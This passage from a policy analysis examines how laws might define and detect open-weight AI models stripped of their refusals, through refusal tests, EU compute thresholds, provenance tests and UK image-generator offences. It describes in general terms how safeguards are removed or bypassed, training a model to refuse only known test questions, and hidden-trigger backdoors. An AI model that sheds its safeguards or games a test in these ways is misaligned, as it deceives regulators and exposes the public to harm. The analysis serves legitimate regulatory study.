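The calculation assumes a practically unlimited supply of questions. If the bank holds only the minimum of 500 and the model answers 7% of them, the chance of passing falls to about one in forty, because the 300 questions drawn are most of the bank. But then the result depends mostly on which questions the company wrote.

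Somebody also has to decide whether each answer is a refusal. Sokhansanj graded 300 answers by hand and had five AI models grade the same ones. On only whether the tested model had complied, agreement with the human grades ranged from 68.3% for Llama 3.3 to 99.7% for GPT-5. Claude 4.5 Sonnet agreed 97.3% of the time. The third column below shows how a grader with that level of agreement would affect the Chinese test, assuming that it misreads refusals and harmful answers equally often.

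| Model's true refusal rate | Chance of passing, perfect grader | Grader wrong about 2.7% of answers | Grader that takes a third of harmful answers for refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 10% | Under 1% | 67% |
| 95% | 57% | 6% | 95% |
| 97% | 98% | 40% | Over 99% |

A model that refuses 97% of forbidden questions is above the pass mark, but the grader's 2.7% error rate makes it fail more often than it passes. Nearly all of the model's answers are refusals, so the grader has many more chances to mistake a refusal for a harmful answer than to mistake a harmful answer for a refusal.

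The last column shows a lenient grader, which is a realistic problem. Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet, graded nearly 2,500 answers from AI models in a trial published in July 2026. In 15% of them, the answer included a warning that the request was dangerous and then supplied the content. These were about a third of the answers that weren't full refusals. A grader that checked only the opening lines would mark them as refusals, and a model that should fail would pass two times in three.

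Asking more questions would reduce the effect of chance but not the grading errors. On 3,000 questions, the model with a true refusal rate of 93% would almost never pass under a perfect grader. Under the lenient grader, it would pass about four times in five, because its measured refusal rate of 95.3% is above the pass mark. The 2025 standard has people check refusals by hand, which should help with answers that open with a warning, but hand-checking 3,000 answers for every model would be expensive.

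Chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request on one try and answer it on the next. If a model refuses each request 95% of the time, someone who makes the same request 14 times has a better than even chance of getting an answer. A test that asks each question once can't distinguish this model from one that always refuses 95% of the questions and always answers the rest, even though a criminal who keeps repeating a refused question could get an answer only from the first model.

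### How stripped models scored

Most stripped models fail refusal tests by such a wide margin that an error of a few points wouldn't change the result. Sokhansanj put the 50 requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. In the journal article, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, with a standard deviation of 11.4 points. The unmodified models averaged 19.2%, and the most compliant of them reached 39%. Another version of the study gives slightly lower averages of 74.1% and 18.8%. A cutoff at 50% compliance would probably have classified nearly all 25 models correctly.

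China's 95% pass mark would not separate stripped models from ordinary ones. The average official release in this trial complied with 19% of forbidden requests, so it refused only 81% and would count as uncensored. The comparison is rough, because a Chinese company would have written different questions and Sokhansanj counted partial answers as compliance. The 95% mark makes more sense for a service whose owner can keep working on the model until it passes.

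The choice of questions matters at least as much as the pass mark. When Sokhansanj asked for harmful instructions, such as a script for a phishing scam, unmodified models complied with practically none of the requests and modified ones with more than 75%. The gap was smallest for requests for biased content. Sokhansanj suggests that people who strip models may not care much about permitting bias. A test meant to detect stripping should therefore ask mainly about scams and malware, where modified and unmodified models differ most.

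Compressing a stripped model doesn't seem to stop the test from detecting it. Sokhansanj found no systematic link between a model's compliance and its size or level of compression, and the second most compliant model in the trial was a compressed copy. Model 5, the compressed copy of a stripped model, and its original would probably both fail, though an official would still have to test each one.

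Tech Against Terrorism made its trial deliberately lenient, asking each question once, in text, with no follow-up and no attempt to trick the model. It had listed 152 ways terrorists might misuse AI, and it tested 26 of them on 27 models, 23 of which had open weights. Two of the models were stripped versions, included as a worst case. One complied with 89% of the requests and the other with all of them.

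The ordinary models did poorly too. Across the trial, 57% of answers were full refusals. The models refused around 80% of requests about explosives, but complied with about two-thirds of those about planning with AI agents and about operational security, such as how a group can avoid detection. A stripped model therefore differs clearly from an ordinary one on explosives, but much less on operational security.

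The wording of a request also changed the results. Tech Against Terrorism kept the technical content of its requests the same but stated a harmful purpose in one version, no purpose in another and a research purpose in a third. Models complied 17% of the time with the harmful purpose and 42% of the time with the research purpose. A law with a pass mark would need to specify the exact wording of the questions, because a regulator could change whether a model passes by adding or removing a sentence about research. The research version is probably the better test, since few people planning an attack will say so.

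### Refusing, helping and being able to help

A model may comply with a harmful request and still give a wrong or useless answer, so Sokhansanj's count doesn't show how many answers would have worked. The count does treat nonsense as a refusal. Only 2.6% of the modified models' answers were nonsense, but clumsy editing could damage a model so that it produces more, and the count would then overstate how often that model refuses.

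Tech Against Terrorism tried to measure how much an answer would help someone. For each request, it had software run equivalent web searches and collect what a competent person could find in a comparable time, then graded how far the model's answer went beyond that. Around a third of the answers gave real assistance beyond an ordinary search. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, 15 of the 27 models went beyond public sources at least once, and nine of those gave accurate, usable instructions.

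This is closer to what a law on dangerous models should test, because it addresses the common objection that the information is already on the internet. It is also harder to enforce. The comparison changes whenever somebody publishes or deletes a web page, so a model could become legal or illegal without being modified. Graders must know whether a recipe for an explosive is correct, and the evidence in court would include the recipe.

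A study of GLM-5.3 by Fasano and colleagues, published through Anthropic in September 2026, tested whether a model could do harmful work at all. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk 2026) reports the results. In one test, the model had to build a complete working attack on a known flaw in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12%. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability, succeeded in 56. On 100 harder tasks, which required taking full control of other programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%.

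An attacker can keep trying and may need only one success, so even a twelve percent rate could be enough. In another trial, a researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a copy of a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of the researcher's attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

Comparing GLM-5.3 with the previous version, GLM-5.2, released about two months earlier, shows how little a refusal test reveals about ability. CAISI (2026), the US government's center for testing AI models, examined GLM-5.2 as Zhipu had released it and found that its safeguards allowed it to help develop attacks on software. Yet Vonk reports that GLM-5.2 scored zero on the 100 harder tasks, as did Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The two GLM models might well look equally permissive on a refusal test about hacking, although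 only GLM-5.3 could complete any of the harder tasks.

GLM-5.3 was dangerous even without being stripped. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic had an interest in that comparison, but CAISI separately described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Vonk estimates that removing the safeguards costs about $1,200, compared with the $200 one team spent on a model with 70 billion weights. Removing them also makes less difference than usual, because they are already so easy to bypass. Zhipu, which developed GLM-5.3, was one of the companies that drafted TC260's refusal rules.

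A law could combine the tests and cover only models that answer harmful requests and whose answers can do serious harm. That would exempt weak models. The most common size in Sokhansanj's collection was about 8 billion weights, small enough for a home graphics card, and few models of that size are likely to build working attacks on a browser. A combined test for hacking would probably leave a regulator with a short list of the most capable stripped models to examine instead of thousands. But it would miss harms that take little ability, such as encouraging a lonely user to build a bomb.

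The combined test would also cover the unmodified GLM-5.3 that Zhipu released. That is the right result if the law is meant to keep dangerous models out of circulation, but not if it is meant to punish people who remove safeguards.

### Published questions and secret ones

If a law punishes people for failing a test, they need to know what the test contains, but a published test is easy to prepare for. A seller who had all 500 questions could train a stripped model to refuse those and still answer everything else. This would be easier than hiding a model's harmful behavior behind a secret phrase, as Qi and colleagues did, and the buyer wouldn't need a password.

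Sokhansanj worried about the opposite effect. People who strip models may train them on well-known public sets of harmful questions, so a stripped model could look more compliant on those sets than it is in general. Sokhansanj therefore wrote new questions and published them with the study so that others could check the work. Because the new questions are now public too, later researchers can't assume that no model has been trained on them.

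The 2025 standard comes close to encouraging companies to train for the test. One measure it suggests is to build a bank of questions that draw risky answers from the model, use the bank to improve the model, and then test the model again. The passage doesn't require new questions for the second test. This is a sensible way for a company to fix the faults it finds in its chatbot, but it is weak proof for a regulator, because a model can learn to refuse particular questions without learning to refuse similar ones.

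The standard also has companies update their question banks at least once a month. This limits memorization, but an unchanged model can then pass in March and fail in April. A company running a service can retrain its model after it fails, but someone who posted weights in March can't recall the copies. A law would have to specify which month's questions applied.

Keeping the questions secret avoids most of this, but it denies developers advance notice of what the test requires. An American executive order of June 2, 2026 directs federal agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability and to decide how much ability brings a model within the government's review scheme. Secrecy may be tolerable while review is voluntary. If the same result could bring a fine or a prison sentence, developers could reasonably object that they couldn't check their own models beforehand.

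Regulators could publish the subjects, grading rules, pass mark and some practice questions, but keep the actual test questions secret. The company behind model 3, the business chatbot that lost refusals by accident, would benefit most, because it could run the practice test after every round of fine-tuning and discover the lost refusals before its customers did. A hobbyist who strips models on purpose would learn only which questions to train on. Of the definitions considered so far, a refusal test is the only one likely to catch model 3.

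Either way, someone has to run the secret test. Hugging Face has too many uploads to test them all, and it couldn't test any without a copy of the questions. A regulator could test a model after a complaint, or once its downloads passed a set number. That would leave many stripped models untested, though perhaps not the ones that matter most, since models from a few accounts get most of the downloads.

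### Failing without being stripped

Model 1, the base model, would probably fail any refusal test, although nobody has removed anything from it. If asked for a phishing email, it may write the email, or it may add three more requests as if completing a list, which a grader following Sokhansanj's rules would count as non-compliance. The model could score quite differently if the tester wrote the opening words of an answer and left it to continue.

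Exempting base models would not help Mistral, because its official chat model refuses so few requests that it would probably still fail a test with a 50% pass mark. The law would then treat the company like someone who had stripped the safeguards from a Llama model.

A comparative test might do better than a fixed pass mark. An official could check whether a model refuses much less than the model it came from. The base model would pass because it has no parent, while model 2, the deliberately stripped chat model, would fail. Model 4, retrained only to answer political questions, should show no large drop on a list of questions about weapons and malware. Sampling luck would matter less, since a typical stripped model differs from an ordinary one by about 60 points in Sokhansanj's figures. Officials would also not need to agree on a single pass mark for every model.

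Comparing a model with its parent could make a large company's official product look like a partly stripped copy of another company's model, though. The unmodified model that complied with 39% of Sokhansanj's requests was DeepSeek's own release, made by fine-tuning an Alibaba model on text generated by R1. Sokhansanj describes unmodified Alibaba models as generally good at refusing. The tester would also have to know which model was the parent, and an uploader could avoid the comparison by leaving that off the page.

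## The European Union's compute threshold and the proof of a model's origin

A law could also define a stripped model by what someone did to it. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has such a rule for people who change other companies' models, but it concerns the size of the change, not its purpose. The Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, roughly whoever develops the model and supplies it in the EU under their own name. Under the Act, changing an existing model can produce a new one, but the Act doesn't specify how much someone has to change to become a provider.

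The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) filled that gap. Someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). The Commission's "indicative criterion" is whether the change takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

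The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Its enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. The Commission can restrict a model's market access and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). None of the 2026 amendments to the Act described in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) concerns the one-third rule.

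### Sixteen minutes and fifteen years

Compute here means the number of FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, that training takes. For large language models of the usual design, the annex to the guidelines estimates it with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model reads during training. The six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. Making a prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights afterward takes about four more.

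The most common size in Sokhansanj's collection of modified models is 8 billion weights. If a developer trained a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens, training took 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the threshold for a modifier is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Fine-tuning the model on 10 million tokens takes 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is 500,000 times less than the threshold. Removing refusals takes far fewer than 10 million tokens, as the lower rows of this table show.

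| Change to the 8-billion-weight model | Tokens | FLOP | Distance below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training that just reaches the threshold | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ | None |
| Fine-tuning on a fairly large collection | 10 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 500,000 times |
| Fine-tuning on 100 examples, counting repeats | 250,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 20 million times |
| Activation editing | 100,000 | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 150 million times |

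The token counts in the last two rows are assumptions, but they could be wrong by a factor of a thousand without changing the result. The activation-editing row uses 2 × P × D instead of 6 × P × D because that method runs text through the model without training it.

The annex also shows how to convert chip time into FLOP. It gives a speed for the Nvidia H100, a chip widely used to train AI models, and assumes the chip does useful work half the time. At that rate, a single H100 would need about 15 years to reach the threshold and 16 minutes to finish the 10-million-token job.

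The number of weights appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so for someone who trains all of a model's weights, the threshold is a third of the tokens used in the original training. If the original developer used 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is 5 trillion. The 40,000 prompts behind Perplexity's R1 1776 would come to 40 million tokens, at 1,000 tokens each.

Modifiers often don't know how much compute the original developer used. If they can't reasonably find out or estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of its general threshold for that type of model. That is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) for other general-purpose models. For the example model, this fallback is about a seventh of the threshold that would apply if the original compute were known, but it is still nearly 70,000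 times the compute used by the 10-million-token job.

Merging might be an exception. Blending two finished models takes almost no computing, but the annex includes the compute behind the blended weights in the merged model's total. The rule on modifiers doesn't specify whether the second model's training counts as compute "used for the modification". If it does, a hobbyist who blends a stripped model with another of similar size could pass the one-third mark while the person who stripped the model stays far below it, which the Commission presumably didn't intend.

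### Why the Commission chose compute

The Commission wanted a test that modifiers could apply to themselves. It thought a precise list of the abilities that make a model general-purpose was unworkable, because such models can do so many things. Compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission made the threshold relative to the original model so that it would treat modifiers of small and large models alike.

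It concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. In the examples in its annex, a language model with 3.8 billion weights falls below the 10²³ mark for a general-purpose model, while one with only 600 million exceeds it because its developer trained it on about eleven times as much text.

Still, compute gives some indication of how much a model has learned, but almost none of whether it will refuse a request. Stripping a model adds no knowledge to it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) cites research finding that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. The paper's concern is a developer who trains a model to just under a legal limit and adds the rest of the compute later, calling it fine-tuning. The one-third rule is a reasonable answer to that developer, who is in effect building a new model, but the person stripping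 a model on a $400 laptop is not building one.

The European Commission knows that its rule will rarely apply. It calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking" and, in its *General FAQ*, presents the high threshold as a way to spare the vast majority of developers. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) reports that respondents to the public consultation pointed out that changes requiring little compute could alter a model's risks, and that the Commission's AI Office acknowledged the problem. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, calls the result a "regulatory blind spot" because the most dangerous modifications need hardly any compute.

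Lowering the threshold wouldn't fix this. To cover a fine-tuning job of 10 million tokens, the Commission would have to lower it 500,000-fold. It would then also cover a large share of the businesses that fine-tune a model to draft contracts or answer customers, because they often use more data than removing refusals requires. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes that a limit on the amount of fine-tuning data has the same defect. A modifier can also stop just below such a limit.

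### The rule behind the number

Compute is only an indicator, and the Commission could in principle treat a change that uses little compute as significant. *The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, proposes a hybrid legal test in which compute is one element. According to Endal and colleagues' summary, Hacker and Holweg consider a change substantial if it substantially alters a model's behavior or risk profile, and their examples include fine-tuning and jailbreaking through changes to a model's parameters. This test would probably cover deliberate safety-stripping, but it could also cover a great deal of ordinary fine-tuning.

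The Commission's own wording is harder to apply to the example model. Stripping doesn't make a model more general, and it barely changes scores on general-knowledge tests. The remaining criterion is systemic risk, which under the Act is specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in that group if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the example model's training used about a fourteenth of that.

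A stripped copy of a very advanced open-weight model is a closer case. Removing its refusals could plausibly increase the danger to public security, which is part of the Act's definition of systemic risk. But the Commission refuses to accept safeguards as a reason to classify an advanced model as free of systemic risk, because in its view they only mitigate a risk that is still there. A modifier could therefore argue that removing safeguards doesn't create the risk. This argument is a little strained, since removing a mitigation obviously matters to the people it protected, but a court would have to address it.

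The Commission's reason for putting duties on modifiers also fits stripping badly. The Commission argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the systemic risk. But anyone who publishes the weights of a capable chat model in 2026 can foresee that someone will strip it, probably within weeks. By the Commission's reasoning, the original developer keeps the duty to plan for stripping.

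Neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who is responsible for changes below the threshold. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) takes this to imply that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes it didn't make. The law firm also points out that if nobody updates the documentation after a small change, the Act's transparency rules fail for that version of the model. Someone could then post a stripped Llama model in the EU without becoming its provider, and any documentation would describe the model that Meta released.

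### What the duties would achieve

A modifier who crossed the threshold would take on the duties of an ordinary provider, which are mostly paperwork and which the Commission limits to the modification itself. The modifier would have to document the change for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the data used in the modification. A modifier based outside the EU would also have to appoint a representative there.

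Many uploaders would be exempt from half of these duties. If they release the model under a free and open-source license, publish its weights, architecture and usage information, and don't make money from it, they need neither the technical documentation nor the representative. They still need the copyright policy and the data summary. If a hobbyist spent 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP on removing the example model's refusals, the summary might reveal that the training set consisted of harmful requests and helpful answers, but none of these duties requires the model to refuse anything.

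Someone who sells a stripped model as a paid service, as in model 6, couldn't use the exemption if users could reach the model only by paying. A hobbyist might not need the exemption, because the Act covers models that people supply "in the course of a commercial activity". However, the Commission lists uploading a model to a public repository as an example of putting it on the market, and it treats the developer, not the repository, as the provider.

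The exemption could even discourage developers from forbidding people to remove refusals. To qualify as open source, a license has to let anyone alter the model without restriction, although it may include reasonable safety terms about what people use the model for. A clause against removing refusals restricts how people can alter the model, so on a literal reading, a developer who added one would lose the exemption.

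Only providers of models with systemic risk have to assess and reduce dangers. They must test the model, report serious incidents, protect it against theft and notify the Commission within two weeks. A modifier who crossed the threshold with such a model would take on all these duties, but crossing it would require so much compute that in practice the modifier would be another large AI company.

The AI Office also seems to have companies in mind when it plans enforcement. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the office relies mainly on technical discussions with developers and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fail. Such discussions would probably be hard to hold with a developer who has published one model and is known only by an account name.

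The EU's separate ban on AI tools for sexual images doesn't depend on compute, so an EU definition doesn't have to use the one-third rule.

### A definition based on history

A statute could instead define a stripped model by its history, as one that someone made by changing another model in order to remove its refusals. This definition wouldn't require a compute threshold or a pass mark. It would exclude model 1, the base model, and the official Mistral chat model that answers most harmful requests, because nobody stripped either of them.

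*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* lists a similar criterion, whether someone has altered the model's safety features, among possible triggers for regulation. It objects that rules based on the type of modification ignore the size of the change, may be too strict and can become outdated as techniques change. Wording based on purpose avoids the last problem because it would cover removal methods not yet invented. But a prosecutor would then have to prove where the model came from, that someone changed it, and what they meant to achieve.

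The easiest evidence of a model's origin is the uploader's statement, such as the declarations on Hugging Face that Lin and colleagues mapped. A law could make this statement compulsory, but dishonest uploaders could still leave the field blank or name the wrong parent model, so officials would need some way to check.

The simplest check is to compare hashes, the digital fingerprints that a host can use to block reuploads. If a file's hash matches that of a known stripped model, the two are the same for practical purposes, and an official can prove this in seconds without running either one. A mismatch proves very little, since even the smallest change to the file produces a different hash.

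An official can learn more from hashes by calculating one for each block of weights instead of one for the whole file. If someone edits only a few blocks, the hashes of the others still match the original's, which doesn't happen by coincidence. But compression changes every block, and so does fine-tuning that adjusts all the weights.

### Signatures prove who made a statement

Cryptographic signing connects a file to whoever released it. The developer signs the file's hash with a secret key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the file since. If Meta signs its models, a buyer can tell a real Llama model from an altered one.

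This protects people who want the original. It does little to identify a stripped model, because a file without Meta's signature could be a stripped Llama model, a harmless fine-tuned version, or something unrelated to Meta. The signature doesn't affect how the model behaves, and anyone who modifies the model can leave it out.

Signing would be more useful if everyone who modifies a model had to do it. Each could sign a statement giving the hash of the model they started from, the hash of the model they produced, and the changes they made. The statements would form a chain back to the original developer, and a host could reject any upload with an incomplete chain. But a signature only proves who made a statement, not that it is true. Someone could strip a model's safeguards, sign a declaration that they had improved its grammar, and pass the host's check. The false declaration could later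 help a prosecutor, provided that the signing key could be traced to a real person.

For models that run on a server, hardware can supply part of the proof. In attestation, a secure chip produces a signed report of the software and weights the server has loaded. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of which AI rules remain workable once a model is in use, observes that a modified model can't run in the same attested environment without the attestation reflecting the change. A regulator could require the seller of model 6 to provide such reports. They would show that the seller wasn't running the official model, but wouldn't by themselves show how the two differed. People who run a stripped model at home have no reason to produce a report.

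### Tests that don't depend on the uploader

Statistical tests look for traces of the parent in the model itself. They work because developers start training from random numbers, so two companies that train models of the same design on the same text will still end up with weights that don't correspond. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so the modified model still closely resembles its parent.

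Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) turned this into a formal test in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. The starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is that the two models came from separate random starts. A language model contains thousands of internal units whose order is arbitrary, so shuffling them along with their connections doesn't change any answer. If two models are unrelated, their units should match no better in their actual order than in a shuffled order. The researchers compared the similarity in the actual order with the similarity after many random shuffles.

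The result is a p-value, the probability of a match at least this good if the models were unrelated. In the basic version of the test, if the actual order gives a better match than all 999 shuffles, the p-value is 1 in 1,000, and more shuffles can lower it. A p-value is more suitable for a court than a refusal score because its rate of false alarms is known and doesn't depend on what text the developers used.

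The researchers tested all 210 pairings of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. The tests still worked after extensive fine-tuning. The result is impressive, but 21 models is a small sample of those on Hugging Face, and most of the people who released these 21 weren't trying to hide anything.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle its units before uploading it. The model gives the same answers, but its units no longer line up with the parent's. Zhu and colleagues therefore built another test that first works out which units correspond by comparing the models' internal signals. It still worked after such shuffling, and even after individual layers were retrained from scratch. It also identified which parts of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had gone into the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Unlike the earlier test's p-values, this test's have no mathematical guarantee,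 although they behaved like valid p-values in the experiments.

Both tests need the weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes one that needs only a model's answers, so an official could use it on a paid service. It gives the suspected parent and the suspected derivative the same prompts, then checks whether their outputs are more alike than the parent's are to those of a group of unrelated models. The trial covered more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion weights. When the test reported that one model came from another, it was right 90% to 95% of the time, and it found 80% to 90% of the true derivatives.

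Those figures are good enough to choose which models to investigate, but not to convict anyone. Between one in twenty and one in ten of the positive results in the trial were wrong, and the proportion would rise if officials screened a whole website. Suppose the test finds 85% of true derivatives and wrongly flags 1% of other models. If 1,000 of a website's 100,000 models came from a particular parent, the test would flag 850 models correctly and 990 incorrectly. Officials could then download the flagged open-weight models and test their weights, but they couldn't do that with a closed service unless the law gave them access. The models in the trial were also smaller than the typical stripped model, and a seller's filters might disguise a model's answers.

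### Related models and guilty ones

Proof that two models are related doesn't show which came first, or whether one derives from the other or both derive from the same parent. Release dates and the developer's records will usually settle this. A merged model's origin is harder to establish because it has several parents, and perhaps only one of them was safety-stripped.

Weight tests can also miss distillation, in which a developer trains one model on text that another has written. If the new model starts from fresh random weights, a test should find the two independent, although the new model may have learned its willingness to help with malware from the other. Training a model this way takes much more work than stripping one, so few people would do it only to avoid a law. The history-based definition would arguably not cover the new model anyway, since it never had any refusals to remove.

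The larger gap is proving intent. Once officials know the parent model, they can subtract its weights from the derivative's to see exactly what changed. If the model was stripped by activation editing, this comparison may help considerably to show intent. That method removes the same pattern from many blocks of weights, which should leave a simple, repetitive difference that ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to produce. If that pattern controls refusal, the modifier will struggle to explain the change as an accident. Compression would make the difference harder to detect but would probably not erase it.

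Fine-tuning leaves no such signature. The derivative differs from its parent by many small adjustments, and nobody can tell from them whether the modifier was trying to remove refusals or improve customer service. Prosecutors would have to look for the training data, messages, or the modifier's description of the model. A rule about labels and stated purposes depends on the same kinds of evidence, and a careful modifier would leave as little of it as possible.

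Even perfect evidence that someone intended to suppress a model's refusals wouldn't show whether they meant to cause harm. The researchers who discovered the refusal pattern intended to suppress refusals, and so does a police unit that strips a model for a training exercise. Perplexity had the same intent when it made R1 1776, so the definition would cover that model unless the definition listed which refusals it protects.

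### The company chatbot and the compressed copy

Origin is easy to establish for model 3, the chatbot that lost many of its refusals when a company fine-tuned it on harmless material. The company has no reason to hide which model it started from, and a weight test would confirm the origin. But the company didn't mean to remove the refusals, so the history-based definition doesn't apply. The EU's compute rule wouldn't make the company a provider either, unless it had fine-tuned the model on trillions of tokens.

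People who intend to strip a model could exploit this. *When Safety Routing Breaks* found that 100 harmless examples were enough to weaken a model's refusals. Someone could strip a model by training it on recipes and homework questions, then show the training records to any investigator. According to those records, the result would be another model 3. The method removes fewer refusals than a deliberate attack, which limits its appeal.

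A legislature could narrow this loophole by also covering anyone who releases a modified model knowing that it has lost its refusals. The company behind model 3 would then be liable only if it tested its chatbot and kept selling it after seeing the results, which would give it a reason not to test. To remove that incentive, the law would have to require a test after fine-tuning, and the legislature would again have to choose the questions and a pass mark.

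The difficulty with model 5, the compressed copy of a stripped model, is about people. The copy's hash matches neither the stripped model's nor the original's, but a statistical test should still connect it to both, because compression rounds the weights without rearranging them. So officials could probably prove that the file descends from a stripped model, and could prove which one if they knew of that model.

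If the offense is making a stripped model, however, the person who posted the copy hasn't committed it. A law against distributing any model with such a history would cover that person, even if they convert thousands of models automatically and have never looked at this one. Requiring proof that the poster knew the history would protect someone who hadn't looked, but it would also give the operators of large conversion accounts a good reason to stop reading model cards.

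A definition based on a model's history also continues to apply after someone repairs the model. Someone could download model 2, train it to refuse requests for weapons and malware again, and publish the repaired version. Even if that version passed every refusal test, it would still descend from a model that someone had stripped on purpose. The statute would need a rule for when the definition stops covering a repaired model, and the obvious choice is another test of what the model refuses.

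## British and EU bans on image tools made for sexual abuse

In 2026, Britain and the European Union both outlawed certain AI products because of what they produce. The new laws cover two kinds of output, sexual abuse images of children and fake intimate images of real people who haven't consented. They don't depend on how much compute a modifier used or which model a product came from.

### The British offense

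The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offense to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, or for facilitating their creation. It is also an offense to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service, so the offense can apply to a file of weights, an app or a paid website. The Act covers images that older British laws already prohibit, which are indecent photographs, "pseudo-photographs" and "prohibited images" of children. The Scottish version leaves out "prohibited images."

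The maximum sentence is five years in prison. If a company commits the offense, any director or manager who consented to it or connived in it is also guilty. The offense covers acts abroad by British nationals and British companies. Many of the accounts that post models belong to other people or companies, so a prosecutor would have to argue that offering a download to people in Britain counts as supplying it there.

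The Act defines a generator by its purpose, but it doesn't spell out what a maker must have known or intended. It is clearer about people who possess or supply one. They have a defense if they can prove that they didn't know what it was and had no "cause to suspect". Someone who received a generator without asking for it, and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time, has a defense to possession. The person who made or adapted it can't use either defense.

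Because of the phrase "cause to suspect", operators of large conversion accounts couldn't protect themselves by not reading model cards. A court could find that an explicit title gave an operator cause to suspect, even if the operator's software had copied the model automatically.

The law is more lenient toward hosts. A website that stores users' files commits no offense if it didn't know a file was a generator when it was uploaded, and removes it promptly after finding out. The offense doesn't require hosts to search for such files. This suits a site like Hugging Face, which relies on users to report problems, but a generator with a name that doesn't reveal its purpose could stay up for a long time.

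In March 2026, Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, proposed "minor drafting changes" to this narrow definition to make the offense clear and consistent across the United Kingdom (debate transcript, Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Act became law on April 29, but by late August only a sentencing rule in its chapter on child sexual abuse was in force.

### Why this output is easier to define

The maker of a hacking model can plausibly say it is for security research, but someone who builds a model to make child sexual abuse images has no lawful purpose to claim unless they work for the police or a similar body.

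Lawmakers could ban these tools without cutting off many legitimate users because making or possessing such images is already a crime for almost everybody, whether or not AI produced them. Malware, by contrast, is useful to people who defend computers, and much of what a model can explain about explosives is also in chemistry books. The Act's few exceptions cover people preventing or investigating crime or taking part in criminal proceedings, the intelligence services, and Ofcom, the online safety regulator.

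A prosecutor still has to prove that someone made or adapted the model for this use, but the training data may be stronger evidence here than for other stripped models. If the data includes illegal images, possessing them is a separate crime, and the maker can hardly offer an innocent explanation for having them.

### Testing without committing a crime

A company that tests whether its image model can produce these images has to request one, and if the model produces it, the company has made an illegal image. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported in 2025 that developers couldn't do this kind of safety testing because of their criminal liability. A government memorandum published by the UK Parliament said that developers "cannot identify when safeguards fail" or check whether their fixes work. If a developer ran a Chinese-style refusal test for these images, each of the 300 forbidden requests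 would be an attempt to commit a crime.

The generator offense has an exception for preventing crime, but it is a defense only to a charge of making or possessing the generator. A tester who used the generator to produce abuse images could still be charged under the older offenses of making and possessing such images.

The original bill let the government authorize tests, but only to investigate child sexual abuse image generators. In November 2025, the *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) announced a broader power that also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Ministers can use it to make regulations that give authorized people a defense when they test whether technology can produce this material. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that technology companies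 and child safety charities would be able to test models before release.

The defense requires authorization, so an independent researcher who downloads and tests a suspicious model still risks prosecution. This is a real drawback, because much of the evidence about stripped text models comes from researchers like Sokhansanj, who downloaded some and asked them questions. The government presumably accepts this drawback because offenders could easily use an open exception for "research" as an excuse.

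Authorized testing will also help developers more than prosecutors. A test can show that a model is able to produce the images, but the British offense depends on what someone made the model for, and a general image model may have this ability even if no one intended it.

### Nudification tools in Britain

A nudification tool turns an ordinary picture of a real person into a fake nude one. Since June 29, 2026, the Act's section on "purported intimate image generators" has made it an offense to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply anything for use as one. The maximum sentence is three years. Merely possessing such a tool is not an offense. In February, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* had already brought into force separate offenses of creating or requesting fake intimate images of adults.

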